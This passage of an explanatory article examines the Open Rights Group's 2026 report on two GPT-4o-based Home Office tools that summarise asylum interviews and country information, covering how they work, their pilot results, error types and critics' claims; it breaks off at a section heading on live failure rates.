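# The Open Rights Group's 2026 report on the Home Office's use of ChatGPT technology in asylum decisions

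## What did the Open Rights Group report, and what asylum process does it concern?

On 12 October 2026 the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, published *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a 20-page report on two AI tools that the Home Office uses in asylum casework. Officials at the Home Office, the British interior ministry, decide who receives refugee status in the United Kingdom. The Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) tool summarises transcripts of asylum interviews. The Asylum Policy Search (APS) tool is a chat interface that finds and summarises official information about the countries applicants have left. According to the group, both tools run on GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from the same family as the models that power ChatGPT.

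After a six-month investigation, the group reported these main findings:

- The Home Office does not tell applicants when it uses AI to summarise their case or the information about their country.
- Sampled ACS summaries have a higher error rate in live use than they had in the pilot.
- Home Office specialists checked about 0.3% of ACS summaries between April and July 2026.
- The Home Office has no quality check on the text that APS generates.
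- It has no plans for an independent audit of the tools.
- It has not entered them in the government's public register of algorithmic tools, and has made no effort to bring their use into line with the AI Playbook, the government's own guidance to departments on using AI.

The second and third findings rest on a sample of 203 summaries, the Electronic Immigration Network reported in *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* (2026). Of these, 22% failed a first assessment, compared with 9% in the pilot. The Open Rights Group also writes that ACS summaries have no quality assurance, which is hard to reconcile with 203 of them having been assessed. Its evidence supports the claim that summaries are checked, but very few of them.

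The group makes four recommendations to the Home Office. It says the department should suspend both tools and protect the applicants they have already affected. The department should also commission an independent evaluation and audit of the tools' accuracy in live use, and publish the results. The group wants it to ask the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, the official watchdog for this part of its work, to open an inspection. Finally, the group says the Home Office should not use AI in asylum decisions without proper consultation, compliance with domestic and international law, and full respect for human rights.

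### The publisher and its evidence

The Open Rights Group is a campaigning organisation founded in 2005. *Who We Are* lists its methods as raising awareness, campaigning, lobbying and going to court. It currently runs a campaign called "Ban AI in immigration decisions", which goes further than the October report, whose fourth recommendation would allow AI under certain conditions.

The group had taken a position before it had these findings. In January 2026 it published a paper on the same two tools, *Automating the Hostile Environment*. The "hostile environment" is a common name for British policies that make daily life hard for people without immigration status. In June, about halfway through the investigation, Alsherif and Deen (2026), from the group and SOAS University of London respectively, called in a policy briefing for an independent investigation by the chief inspector's office,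 remedies for affected applicants and consultation before any future deployment.

Most of the evidence, however, comes from the Home Office. Between March and August 2026, two MPs, Bell Ribeiro-Addy (Labour) and Carla Denyer (Green), tabled eleven written questions and sent the minister two letters. The Open Rights Group worked from the ministers' answers, two ministerial letters and six responses to freedom of information requests. Sam Illingworth, who writes the newsletter *Slow AI*, read the ministers' original answers and one of the original disclosures. Illingworth's *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (2026) gives the same sample of 203 summaries and the same 22% failure rate. Readers can therefore reasonably trust the figures the group took from official replies, but its judgements, such as "incompetence" in its report's subtitle, are those of a party to the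 dispute.

### The tools and their rollout

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next word or part of a word. It uses these predictions to write new text in response to a user's instruction, which may come with a document. Unlike an ordinary search, which returns a passage as its author wrote it, a model can produce a summary that reads smoothly but leaves out a fact, shifts the emphasis or includes a statement with no basis in the original. Much of the Open Rights Group's concern is that both tools generate new text, so they can "filter, reframe or omit facts relevant to a decision".

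According to the Open Rights Group, the Home Office uses GPT-4o through Azure AI Foundry, a Microsoft service that lets organisations build their own tools on such models. The report's title is a little loose in referring to ChatGPT, because caseworkers are not pasting interviews into the public chatbot. Illingworth points out that the government has not named the model in any published document, and that the Home Office has publicly referred only to "a Large Language Model". The identification therefore depends on the documents that the group obtained.

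The Home Office says that a person, not either tool, makes the decision, and calls this the "human in the loop" principle. Alex Norris, then the minister responsible, told Parliament on 28 April 2026 that caseworkers cannot use ACS to decide a claim and that it is "an aid to case working" (*Asylum*, one of several answers in the same terms).

Both tools began as small pilots in 2024. On 28 April 2025 the Home Office announced that it would roll them out, saying in a press release that the technology could save caseworkers "up to an hour per case", as the Electronic Immigration Network reported in *Home Office to expand AI use in asylum decision-making* (2025). The hour is the sum of the average savings in the two pilots, 23 minutes for ACS and 37 minutes for APS. On 29 April the department published the research behind those averages, *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making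 process* (2025), which recommended dealing with the tools' known limitations before any full rollout.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May to June 2024 | First phase of the ACS pilot |
| September to October 2024 | Second phase of the ACS pilot |
| October to December 2024 | APS pilot |
| 28 April 2025 | The Home Office announces the rollout |
| 29 April 2025 | The Home Office publishes its evaluation of the pilots |
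| July 2025 | All asylum caseworkers have APS |
| March 2026 | The Open Rights Group publishes a legal opinion on the tools |
| April 2026 | All asylum caseworkers have ACS |
| 12 October 2026 | The Open Rights Group publishes the October report |
| 27 October 2026 | The group publishes a wider report on AI in immigration and at the border |

Three barristers, Robin Allen KC, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson, wrote the 84-page legal opinion for the group. According to the Electronic Immigration Network, they concluded that aspects of the Home Office's use of the tools are likely to be unlawful, particularly where applicants do not know about it. The report of 27 October covers many more systems than these two, and the group alleged "near total secrecy" about them in the press release *New report*.

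### An asylum claim from screening to appeal

Asylum is the process of applying for recognition as a refugee under the 1951 Refugee Convention. In the UK it typically takes several months and sometimes years, according to Walsh (2026) in *Q&A*, a guide from the Migration Observatory at the University of Oxford.

The first stage is screening. An official registers the claim, takes fingerprints and a photograph, and asks about the person's identity, nationality, route to the UK and, briefly, reasons for seeking asylum. Most claims then go forward, but the Home Office can decline to examine one, for example because the person passed through a country that it considers safe. It seldom removes people to such a country on this basis, and did so with 38 people between January 2021 and June 2025.

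The substantive interview comes next. It typically lasts several hours and usually takes place by video link, with an interpreter if the applicant needs one. A caseworker, the Home Office official who handles the claim, asks what has happened to the applicant and what they fear if they go back. Applicants must mention everything they want the caseworker to consider, "or it can count against you", according to the government's online guide, *Claim asylum in the UK*. But the Home Office accepts in its instructions to interviewers, *Asylum interviews* (2025), that some people will not disclose highly sensitive matters in an interview, however well they are interviewed. Applicants can get free legal advice if they can find a lawyer with capacity, but Walsh notes that the adviser is typically not in the room.

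Some applicants never have this interview, because the Home Office can grant protection based on the screening and a questionnaire. Their cases contain no interview transcript for ACS to summarise. The group writes that the Home Office uses both tools in "every asylum decision", but it has documented only that every caseworker has access to them.

During the interview, the caseworker takes notes in a document called the interview record. The applicant gets a copy at the end and a copy of the audio recording later. The Immigration Rules require a written report of every interview and timely access to it for the applicant. Transcripts can run to 50 pages or more, and the decision may come weeks or months after the interview. The Home Office built ACS to help caseworkers get back into a case quickly at this stage. The applicant can read and correct the interview record but does not see the ACS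 summary, as Illingworth observes.

The caseworker also needs to know about conditions in the applicant's country. The main sources are country policy and information notes, or CPINs. A Home Office research team writes them, mostly for countries and types of claim that come up often, and aims to update each one about every two years. According to the Home Office's *Purpose, methodology and use* (2026), a CPIN contains referenced evidence about the country's events, laws and conditions, and an assessment of whether a particular group is generally at risk. Because the assessment is general, the team can record many incidents serious enough to count as persecution and still conclude that most members of the group face no real risk. Caseworkers must therefore look at the facts of each claim, and may depart from the assessment when those facts justify it. APS searches and summarises CPINs and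 another type of official country document, the Country of Origin Information Request. The research team may also have used AI in drafting a CPIN, though the Home Office says a human editor always reviews the result.

The caseworker uses the transcript and the country information to judge whether the applicant's account is believable and whether it meets the legal test. To assess believability, Walsh writes, caseworkers check whether the account is detailed enough, consistent with itself, and consistent with both what the applicant said at screening and the published country information. They must give the applicant a chance to explain discrepancies.

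The legal test has two parts. First, the applicant must show that, on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not), they fear persecution and have a characteristic that could expose them to it. That characteristic must be their nationality, race, religion, political views or membership of a particular social group. Second, they must show a "reasonable likelihood" that on return they would face persecution, would lack protection from their own state and could not safely move elsewhere in the country. The Home Office describes this threshold as low. Persecution has to be severe, which can include killings by the state, torture and sexual violence, but also an accumulation of smaller harms, such as denial of schooling, work and medical care. No single fact decides a claim based on accumulated harms, so a summary that omits several minor facts could weaken the whole case.

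The caseworker then grants or refuses protection in writing. Since 2 March 2026, successful applicants have received permission to stay for 30 months, after which the Home Office reviews whether they still need protection. Refused applicants must leave the country if they have no other ground to stay and either do not appeal or lose their appeal. The government's guide *Claim asylum in the UK* explains that officials can then detain them without further warning and remove them by force. In practice, many stay because the Home Office cannot remove them. A person who is wrongly refused and then removed returns to the danger they fled.

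Most refused applicants can appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, an independent body where a judge hears the case afresh. In 2025 judges overturned around two in five of the refusals that reached a hearing, according to Walsh's figures. This is not evidence about ACS, which did not reach all caseworkers until April 2026, but it shows that initial refusals were often unsound before then. Applicants have no right of appeal if a caseworker certifies their claim as "clearly unfounded", according to the Home Office's interview guidance. A CPIN can include a view on whether refused claims from a country are likely to be clearly unfounded, so country information can affect the right of appeal as well as the decision on the claim.

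The appeal system may soon change. The Immigration and Asylum Bill, which passed from the House of Commons to the House of Lords on 18 November 2026, would create an Independent Immigration Appeals Authority, according to the Home Office's *Immigration and Asylum Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026). In *What is Next for the Immigration Tribunal?*, the barrister Jack Dingley expects the authority to take over the tribunal's asylum appeals and begin hearings by the end of 2027. Some of its adjudicators would not need a legal qualification.

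## How do the two AI tools work, and where do they enter a decision?

Caseworkers use ACS after the substantive interview, when they have a transcript and must decide the claim. They can use APS at two points. In the pilot, they used it before the interview and again when they wrote the decision, according to the Home Office's evaluation. Both tools produce text that a caseworker may read before deciding the claim, but neither makes the decision.

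### From interview transcript to summary

The process starts with the transcript, which is already at least one step removed from what the applicant said, because someone has typed up the answers, often after an interpreter put them into English. The Home Office is also gradually introducing transcription software, which it calls "digital interviewing capability". *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), the Open Rights Group's legal opinion by three barristers, describes AI's role in this as unclear. It cites American research in which voice recognition was less accurate for some racial groups, and a February 2026 report from the Ada Lovelace Institute on the risks of AI transcription in social care. If the software does use AI, its mistakes could pass into an ACS summary. Applicants can correct the transcript, but the Home Office's evaluation does not cover whether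 ACS then produces a new summary.

ACS gives the language model the transcript and a prompt, which is a written instruction telling the model what to produce. Such a prompt might set the summary's length and headings, and list facts to include, such as dates, places and the people the applicant fears. The Home Office has refused to publish the prompt it uses. Any summary leaves out some information, so the prompt's wording matters. The barristers cite a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues as evidence that this wording affects how well a model picks out relevant information. For example, a prompt that asks for "key events" could easily produce a thinner account of the applicant's fears than one that asks for every reason they cannot go home.

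The model then generates the summary. Norris told Parliament that ACS uses a model to "extract and summarise information". The word "extract" can mislead, because ACS writes new sentences instead of copying them from the transcript. Johari (2026), writing on the University of London's Refugee Law Initiative blog, describes this as reconstructing testimony. Johari says the model's training data, the framing of the prompt and the compression of a complex story into schematic prose all shape the summary.

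Finally, the caseworker opens the summary. The Home Office describes its purpose as "(re)familiarisation" with a case, which covers both reminding a caseworker of a case and introducing them to it. A caseworker who conducted the interview can use the summary as a reminder, and may notice if something they remember is missing. But the barristers point out that the person who decides the claim is not necessarily the person who conducted the interview. Someone new to the case has no memory of the interview to check the summary against, and the summary may be the first account of the claim they read.

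The Home Office says that ACS "does not learn and change based on user interaction", as the Open Rights Group reported in January. Suppliers normally train such models first, and the models then stay fixed while people use them. But the group is right that ACS can change in other ways, because Microsoft may replace the model version or the Home Office may rewrite the prompt. Any accuracy figure therefore applies only to the model version and prompt tested. The group also suggests that caseworkers' edits could influence later prompts, but it gives no evidence that they have.

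### From a question to country information

To use APS, a caseworker first enters a question. The barristers could find no public explanation of what the Home Office means by a "chat-based interface", but they thought caseworkers probably type requests in their own words, such as one about the risk of violence against gay men in a particular country and year. According to Norris, APS then finds and summarises the CPINs "directly relevant to the inputted query".

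Tools like this usually use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and gives them to a language model along with the question. The Home Office's evaluation does not describe how APS searches, but if the tool follows the usual design, the search can miss an important passage, or the model can misstate a passage that the search found.

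APS is meant to give references with its answers, and the Home Office says caseworkers also need to open the full country document. The references may not be fully reliable. The Open Rights Group cites one caseworker in the pilot who said the tool had failed to provide them, which meant extra checking.

The Home Office deliberately limited what APS can do, to protect caseworkers' independence and discourage over-reliance. Its small set of official sources also makes an answer easier to check. The Open Rights Group objects that CPINs are slow to update and are themselves summaries, so APS produces "summaries of summaries". A caseworker who searched the CPINs by hand would face the same gaps and delays, but APS adds another round of summarising, which can easily drop qualifications. For example, a CPIN might conclude that ordinary supporters of an opposition movement are not generally at risk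 unless the authorities have detained them before. If APS left out that exception, its answer would be good enough for most applicants but badly wrong for one who had been detained.

Such a mistake could do more damage before the interview than after it. A caseworker who does not know that earlier detention matters may not ask about it. The transcript would then contain little or nothing on the subject, and even a perfect summary could not supply the missing information.

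### The model and its suppliers

ChatGPT is a website and app in which OpenAI adds instructions and extra features to a language model. According to the Open Rights Group, the Home Office's tools use only the model, through Microsoft's Azure service. Pasting an interview into ChatGPT is therefore not the same as running it through ACS.

The Open Rights Group's January paper names Methods Analytics as the firm that developed the tools with the Home Office and describes a plan to store ACS data in Amazon's cloud.

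Sources disagree about which model the tools use. The trade publication Computing described ACS as using a "GPT-4-based model" in *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire*, its report on documents obtained by the campaign group Foxglove. The Open Rights Group's January paper uses both "GPT-4" and "ChatGPT-4", though the latter conflates the product with the model. By June, Alsherif and Deen (2026) had named GPT-4o as the model for both tools in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, and the October report does the same.

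GPT-4 and GPT-4o are different models. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4o in May 2024, the month the ACS pilot began. Some writers may be using "GPT-4" for the whole family. The Home Office may also have started the pilot on an older model and switched later, in which case some of the pilot results come from a model it no longer uses. GPT-4o is the best-supported identification for the live tools, because it is the most specific and the group has used it consistently since June.

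It is also unclear which model OpenAI is about to withdraw. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) summarises a WIRED article that described the tools as running on OpenAI's "2023 GPT-4". An OpenAI spokesperson told WIRED that the company would retire GPT-4 in January (2027). Taken literally, that means the 2023 model and not GPT-4o. But the remark appeared in a story about the Home Office's tools, so the spokesperson may have meant whichever model those tools use.

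If the two tools run on GPT-4o, the Home Office will have to move them to another model. The replacement might well make fewer mistakes, since GPT-4o is now old. The department would still need to test it, because failure rates measured on GPT-4o would not apply to the new model.

### How a summary can go wrong

The following passage is invented. It stands for part of an applicant's answer, as an interpreter might put it into English:

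> It was spring, I think, after the holiday. Two men came to the shop and asked about my brother, because he went to the meetings. I went twice, but I never spoke. They put me in a car and kept me for three nights. I do not want to talk about the second night. Afterwards I closed the shop. My cousin saw the same car outside my mother's house, maybe two times.

A summary of this passage could fail in several ways. The summary text in the table is invented too.

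| Type of error | What the summary might contain | What has gone wrong | Possible effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | "Police have issued a warrant for the applicant." | The applicant mentioned neither the police nor a warrant. | The caseworker expects a document that does not exist. |
| Distortion | "In March, two men questioned the applicant about attending political meetings." | The applicant gave no month, and the men asked about the brother. | If the applicant told the screening officer "April", the two accounts now seem to conflict. |
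| Omission | Nothing about the car outside the mother's house | This was the only sign that the men were still interested after the applicant's release. | The danger on return looks smaller. |
| Loss of hesitation | "Two men detained the applicant for three nights." | The refusal to talk about the second night has gone. | The caseworker may miss a sign of torture or sexual violence. |

Invention, usually called hallucination, tends to get the most attention, but the distorted sentence about March could be just as harmful. Caseworkers look for inconsistencies when they judge whether an account is believable, and the summary would have created one. The sentence about three nights is harder to fault because every word is accurate.

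Interpretation makes some of these errors more likely. In some languages, the word that an interpreter translates as "brother" can also mean a cousin or a close friend. A caseworker who suspects this during the interview can ask, but the model receives only the English word. Pauses, tears and changes of tone may already be missing from the transcript, and ACS can remove the few traces that remain. An essay from the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German political foundation, warns that a polished summary can flatten "the very texture that proves a claim". It also describes tidy, coherent stories as seductive to readers. If so, a caseworker may trust a fluent summary more than the halting transcript behind it.

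Research on language models supports several of these concerns. In their opinion for the Open Rights Group, the barristers cite a group of studies, mostly from 2024:

- Wan and colleagues found that models can concentrate on the beginning and end of a long text and handle the middle less well. In an interview that lasts several hours, this would put whatever the applicant says halfway through at most risk.
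- Subbiah and colleagues, who worked with writers to evaluate summaries of short stories, found that models struggled with subtext, meaning what a narrator implies without stating it. The sentence about the second night is an example of subtext.
- Sutriawan and colleagues reviewed the difficulty that models have with ambiguous wording.
- Li and colleagues worked on a related weakness: models are less accurate about cultures that English-language texts seldom describe.

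This research is good evidence of the kinds of mistake to expect, but it cannot be used to estimate a failure rate for ACS, because asylum interviews differ from short stories and other test material, and prompts affect results. The studies' age is less of a problem than it would be for a tool running on a current model, since GPT-4o dates from 2024.

In a newer and much less formal test in October 2026, Illingworth put health questions to four chatbots and reported that their answers no longer contained errors but still left things out. Four chatbots are a small sample, and answering health questions is a different task from summarising an interview. Still, the result suggests that as models improve, they may stop making false statements before they stop omitting information. If the Home Office moved to a newer model, its summaries might therefore still contain omissions, the type of error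 caseworkers are least able to notice.

### Omissions and missing references

If a summary adds a warrant that the applicant never mentioned, a caseworker can look for it in the transcript and find that it isn't there. If the summary leaves out the car, the caseworker has nothing to look up. The summary of the invented passage would still read as a complete story, with a visit, a detention and a closed shop, and only someone who knew the rest of the answer would notice the gap. Illingworth points out that the applicant knows best what should be in the summary but never sees it.

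In the pilot, the summaries did not show where in the transcript each piece of information came from. According to the Home Office's evaluation, the designers left out references to keep the tool technically simpler. Suppose a caseworker doubts the word "March" in a summary of a 50-page transcript. A page reference would let them check it in seconds. Without one, they have to search the transcript, and searching for "March" does not help much if the applicant said "spring, after the holiday". Some caseworkers said the tool saved them little time because the references were missing.

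References would help much less with omissions, because they only link what is in the summary back to the transcript. They might still hint at a gap. If a summary cited pages 3 to 18 and 35 to 50, a careful reader would wonder what was on the pages between. A caseworker who reads the whole transcript, as the rules require, can catch all of these errors, but one who has already read a tidy summary may be less alert to what it left out.

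It is unclear whether the live version of ACS gives references. In April 2025 the Home Office wrote that it could revisit the designers' choice. The barristers wrote in March 2026 that the summaries do not indicate their sources, and Illingworth wrote in October that a caseworker could not trace an error, but both relied on the Home Office's evaluation of the pilot. Norris did not mention references when describing the tool to Parliament just after it went live in April 2026. In October, according to Bot Mutiny, a Home Office spokesperson told WIRED that the AI tools help caseworkers in "navigating interview records and policy information". The word "navigating" may suggest that the summaries point to the transcript, but it far from confirms that they do.

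### A substitute for the unpublished prompt

The Home Office would not release the prompt, so Illingworth wrote a replacement. Illingworth played the applicant in an interview, then ran the prompt a hundred times to show how the result changes.

Repeated runs are useful because a language model can produce different text from the same input. The software often picks among the likely next words with some randomness. Developers can reduce this randomness with a setting usually called temperature, but they do not always remove it. Most differences between two summaries will be harmless changes of wording, but a difference in content is more serious. If the car outside the mother's house appeared in 70 summaries out of 100, whether a caseworker read about it would depend partly on chance.

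Another strength of the test is that Illingworth gave the interview and knew what the summary should contain, so could look for omissions in a way that a caseworker new to a case cannot.

Testing with a substitute prompt can therefore show that a kind of failure is possible and how much summaries of one interview vary under one set of instructions, but not how often ACS fails. The Home Office's prompt might include safeguards that Illingworth's lacks, such as an instruction to preserve any uncertainty about dates, or it might be worse. The department's settings may also differ, and a single interview given for a test cannot represent asylum interviews in general, many of which involve an interpreter and an applicant describing traumatic events.

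The Home Office could settle much of this itself by running ACS repeatedly on interviews that its specialists have already read in full. It has the real prompt and settings, and a large supply of transcripts.

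## What did the Home Office's pilots find before the rollout?

The Home Office's evaluation of the 2024 pilots reported that both tools saved caseworkers time and that neither appeared to change the quality of their decisions. It also reported that 9% of ACS summaries were inaccurate or missing information. Specialists removed those summaries before caseworkers could use them, so the pilot could not show what happens when a caseworker relies on a faulty one.

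### How the Home Office ran the pilots

The Home Office wanted to know whether the tools affected productivity and decision quality, had unintended consequences, gave caseworkers the information they needed and saved money. It also wanted to know what caseworkers thought of the tools. In each pilot, it compared a group who had the tool with a group who worked as usual.

| | ACS | APS |
|---|---|---|
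| Caseworkers with the tool | 60 in the first phase, 45 in the second | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Survey replies | 26 after the first phase, 6 after the second | 39 |
| Caseworkers interviewed | 11 | 10 |

The two ACS phases each ran for eight weeks in the same two decision-making units, where caseworkers interview applicants and decide claims. The APS pilot used two other units. The second ACS phase received only six survey replies, so the Home Office left them out of its analysis.

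The Home Office does not explain how it assigned caseworkers to the groups. If managers picked caseworkers for the test group, or keen ones volunteered, that group may have been faster to begin with. Random assignment would have made this much less likely.

In the ACS pilot, caseworkers in both groups logged about 3.2 cases each per phase. In the APS pilot, those with the tool logged about 5.4 cases each, and those without it about 7.1. If the tool saved time on every case, caseworkers who had it should, if anything, have logged more cases. The Home Office does not discuss the difference, which may only mean that some people logged their cases less diligently or worked fewer hours.

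### The time savings

Caseworkers with ACS reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average than those without it, a saving of 32%. The Home Office does not publish the average times, but these figures imply about 72 minutes without ACS (23 ÷ 0.32) and about 49 with it. The 32% saving applies only to reviewing the transcript, which is one part of the work on a claim.

How caseworkers saved the 23 minutes is less clear. In interviews, they described the summary as a refresher that oriented them to the basis of the claim. A caseworker who already knows the outline of a claim may well read the full version faster, but may also skim it or skip pages that the summary makes seem unimportant. The time saving alone does not distinguish between these possibilities.

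With APS, caseworkers saved 37 minutes per case on country research, about 12 before the interview and 25 when writing the decision. The two groups had a similar mix of nationalities and reasons for claiming asylum, so the Home Office thinks differences between cases are unlikely to explain much of the saving. It gives no percentage for APS, but on the day the evaluation came out, Angela Eagle, then the minister for asylum, told the radio station LBC that the time spent searching country information could fall by "nearly half". If so, caseworkers without APS spent a little over 74 minutes per case on this research.

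A day earlier, in the press release *Sex offenders to be stripped of refugee protections*, the Home Office had promised savings of an hour per case. That figure combines savings from different units, and the evaluation contains no results for caseworkers who used both tools. The press release does not mention the faulty summaries.

These savings are based on averages of times that caseworkers reported themselves. The Home Office does not publish how widely the times varied, so readers cannot tell how much of either saving might be due to chance.

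### The summaries that specialists removed

Technical specialists, who check the quality of caseworkers' work, reviewed every ACS summary before it went into the pilot. They rejected 9%, and caseworkers handled those cases without a summary. The Home Office does not say how many summaries ACS produced. If the 334 logged cases were the ones whose summaries passed, the specialists rejected about 33.

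The evaluation does not break the failures down by type. A wrong date and a missing account of torture would both count towards the 9%. The Home Office also does not publish the standard the specialists applied, so summaries with smaller mistakes may have passed.

The time savings and quality results therefore apply to ACS with its worst output removed. To be confident of the same results in live use, the Home Office would have to keep checking every summary, which could easily take more time than it saves. A specialist has to read the transcript to find omissions, and that took caseworkers without ACS about 72 minutes. If the check takes more than 23 minutes, it uses more staff time than the summary saves the caseworker. The published saving excludes the specialists' time.

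Without the check, caseworkers save the full 23 minutes but also receive the faulty summaries. This is close to what happened after the rollout, when specialists checked very few summaries.

The Home Office reports no specialist review of APS. Caseworkers said the tool gave sufficient information and references for 82% of queries. They can judge well whether an answer is useful, but they are less able to judge whether it is complete, because someone who has not read the full country document cannot know that APS has left out an exception. The pilot therefore produced no error rate for APS.

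### Decision quality

To find out whether the tools affected decisions, reviewers assessed a small sample of cases from each group using Calibre, the Home Office's system for recording quality checks. They "sustained" a similar proportion of decisions in both groups. In the ACS pilot, they attributed none of the failures to the tool.

The Home Office describes this result more cautiously in its key findings, where it writes that the tools "did not appear to impact negatively or positively on decision quality", than in its conclusion, where it writes that ACS "did not impact on decision quality". The cautious wording is better because the Home Office does not publish the sample sizes or the proportions it compared.

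Even a large sample from these pilots would have missed quite serious effects. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, gives the usual results of Calibre checks. Between April 2024 and March 2025, a period that covers both pilots, reviewers rated 51% of sampled decisions satisfactory. They judged another 42% unsatisfactory but with the correct outcome, and 7% unsatisfactory with the wrong outcome.

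Even if reviewers had checked all 429 cases logged in the ACS pilot, chance alone could have produced a gap of around 11 percentage points between the groups, given a satisfactory rate of about 51%. Even then, the pilot could easily have missed an increase from 7% to 12% in the share of wrong outcomes caused by ACS. A dip sample is smaller, so it could miss larger effects.

The Home Office's target is for 75% of decisions to be satisfactory, but only about half were. So even if decisions made with the tool were of "similar quality" to those made without it, many could still be poor.

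The Calibre data are also in doubt. For the year to October 2025, Tuckett's inspectors calculated that 54% of decisions were satisfactory, while the Home Office's own analysis gave 62%, and the inspectors could not reconcile the two. Senior caseworkers, who check the technical specialists' assessments of decisions, rated only 28% of those assessments satisfactory between April 2024 and March 2025. This is a reason to treat the 9% as an estimate, but it does not show that specialists missed errors in ACS summaries, because comparing a summary with a transcript is a different and probably easier task than assessing a decision.

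### Bias and over-reliance

The Home Office checked whether the tools affected some groups of applicants differently and whether caseworkers relied on them too heavily. In the ACS pilot, it found no significant difference in outcomes between the test and comparison groups for the most common nationality, but it accepts that the numbers were too small to test all characteristics fully. For APS, it reports similar outcomes across nationalities and reasons for claiming asylum. Norris told Parliament in April 2026 that the department had completed equality and data protection assessments for both tools before the pilots began. The department could use those assessments to identify risks, but not to measure the tools' actual effects.

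The evidence on over-reliance comes from interviews. None of the 11 caseworkers interviewed about ACS felt that the summary had influenced their decisions or could do so. This is weak evidence, because people often do not notice what has influenced them. It is also hard to reconcile with the finding that summaries oriented caseworkers to the basis of a claim. If a summary shapes someone's first understanding of a case, it could affect the decision.

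A better test would have used practice cases with no real applicants. Some caseworkers would have received summaries with known errors, and the Home Office would have counted how many errors they caught, but it reports no such test.

### The survey in numbers of people

Much of the later debate about the tools has relied on percentages from very small surveys. The numbers of people below are calculated from the published percentages and the number of replies.

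| Survey answer | Published figure | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| ACS helped them understand the case quickly | 77% | 20 of 26 |
| Would continue to use ACS | 65% | 17 of 26 |
| ACS gave the right amount of information | 42% | 11 of 26 |
| Not fully confident in ACS summaries | 23% | 6 of 26 |
| Confident that APS represented the CPIN accurately | 79% | 31 of 39 |
| Would continue to use APS | 54% | 21 of 39 |
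| Not confident in the accuracy of APS | 5% | 2 of 39 |

The 23% that critics and ministers both cite is therefore about six people. Another 34 members of the first ACS test group did not reply, so the share of the whole group who lacked full confidence could have been anywhere from 10% to 67%. The six people's doubts still deserve attention, because the specialists had already removed the summaries they considered faulty.

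The Open Rights Group cites the 23% for ACS alongside the 5% for APS, but the two figures measure different things. The ACS figure counts people who were "not fully confident", which can include those with only slight doubts, while the APS figure counts people who were "not confident". Comparing them makes caseworkers seem far more doubtful about ACS. In the APS survey, about eight of the 39 people, or 21%, did not say they were confident. On that measure, the two tools did about equally well.

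The results were less favourable in a larger survey that the chief inspector's office ran in July 2025, when all units had APS but before the rollout of ACS. Of the 138 caseworkers who rated the AI tools they had used, 72 (52%) agreed that the information was accurate and relevant, 21 disagreed and the rest were neutral. The comparison with the pilot is rough because some respondents had used other AI tools, but Tuckett also concluded that the reliability of APS "varied".

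### Caveats and recommendations

The Home Office acknowledges several of these weaknesses. It warns that the pilots were small and can only indicate what a full rollout might look like. It chose the units because they were available, so they may not represent other units. The results may also be affected by people misremembering and by differences between those who responded and those who did not. The pilots did not answer one of its original questions, whether the tools save money, because that required a larger sample and knowing the full cost of deployment.

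The evaluation recommends fixing known limitations before a full rollout, monitoring the tools continuously in the early stages, including for different effects on different types of case, and carrying out a full evaluation after deployment. These sensible recommendations treat the pilots as a first step, but a year later the Home Office was still using the pilot results as its evidence of accuracy. An MP asked what assessment it had made of the tools' benchmarking, validation methods and error rates. In an answer on 20 April 2026, shortly before ACS went live, Norris repeated the 9% and 23% figures and cited no later test. On benchmarking and validation, Norris gave the numbers of logged cases, which measure how much data the pilots collected, not how accurate the tools were. Norris added that the Evaluation Taskforce, a Cabinet Office team, had reviewed and agreed the methods.

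The Home Office refused a request for more information about the evaluation under the Freedom of Information Act. In June 2026 the Information Commissioner, who rules on such disputes, upheld the refusal. According to the ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), the department could withhold the information because it concerned the formulation of government policy and had been provided in confidence.

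### Foxglove's criticism and the Home Office's reply

The campaign group Foxglove was among the first to criticise the pilot results. It had previously brought a legal challenge against the Home Office's algorithm for processing visa applications, which the department then withdrew in 2020.

In *The Home Office's new "ChatGPT-style" LLM tool is riddled with mistakes* (May 2025), first published in Byline Times as *Why the Home Office's 'AI Asylum Success Story' Was Anything But*, Campbell objected to the description of 9% as a "small proportion". He contrasted the errors with the government's claim to journalists that the tool would save "44 years of time", and noted that 90,686 cases were waiting for an initial decision at the end of 2024. If ACS had summarised one interview for each case, the pilot's error rate would have meant about 8,200 faulty summaries.

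Campbell also worries that language models absorb prejudice from the internet text used to train them and could pass it on to busy caseworkers. The pilot was too small to settle this. But Campbell gives the Home Office some credit for running trials and publishing the results before introducing such tools.

One of Foxglove's claims is wrong. Campbell writes that half of the caseworkers who tested ACS said it gave them incorrect information, citing Context's *AI will help make 'life-or-death' calls in rammed UK asylum system* (2025). That news report said that less than half had found the information correct. Both versions come from a survey in which 42% thought ACS gave the right *amount* of information. A caseworker could find a summary too short or too long without finding mistakes in it.

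Martha Dark, Foxglove's founder, told Context that keeping a human in the loop does not remove the risk if that human relies on an inaccurate summary. The pilot provides no evidence against this, because the specialists had removed the summaries they found inaccurate.

Later in 2025, Foxglove obtained official documents through freedom of information requests and shared them with The i Paper. The resulting coverage again focused on the 9% figure, which the Home Office had already published in April. According to Computing, the department planned to finish rolling out ACS by January 2026; it finished about three months later. The Home Office refused to give Foxglove the tool's equality impact assessment. Tim Squirrell, Foxglove's head of strategy, called on the department to halt the rollout until it explained how it would deal with the errors.

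A Home Office spokesperson replied that the technology would help caseworkers "make accurate, evidence-based decisions" and spend less time on administrative tasks. In the statement as Computing printed it, the spokesperson did not mention the 9% or explain what the department had done about it.

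## How often did summaries fail once the tool was in use?

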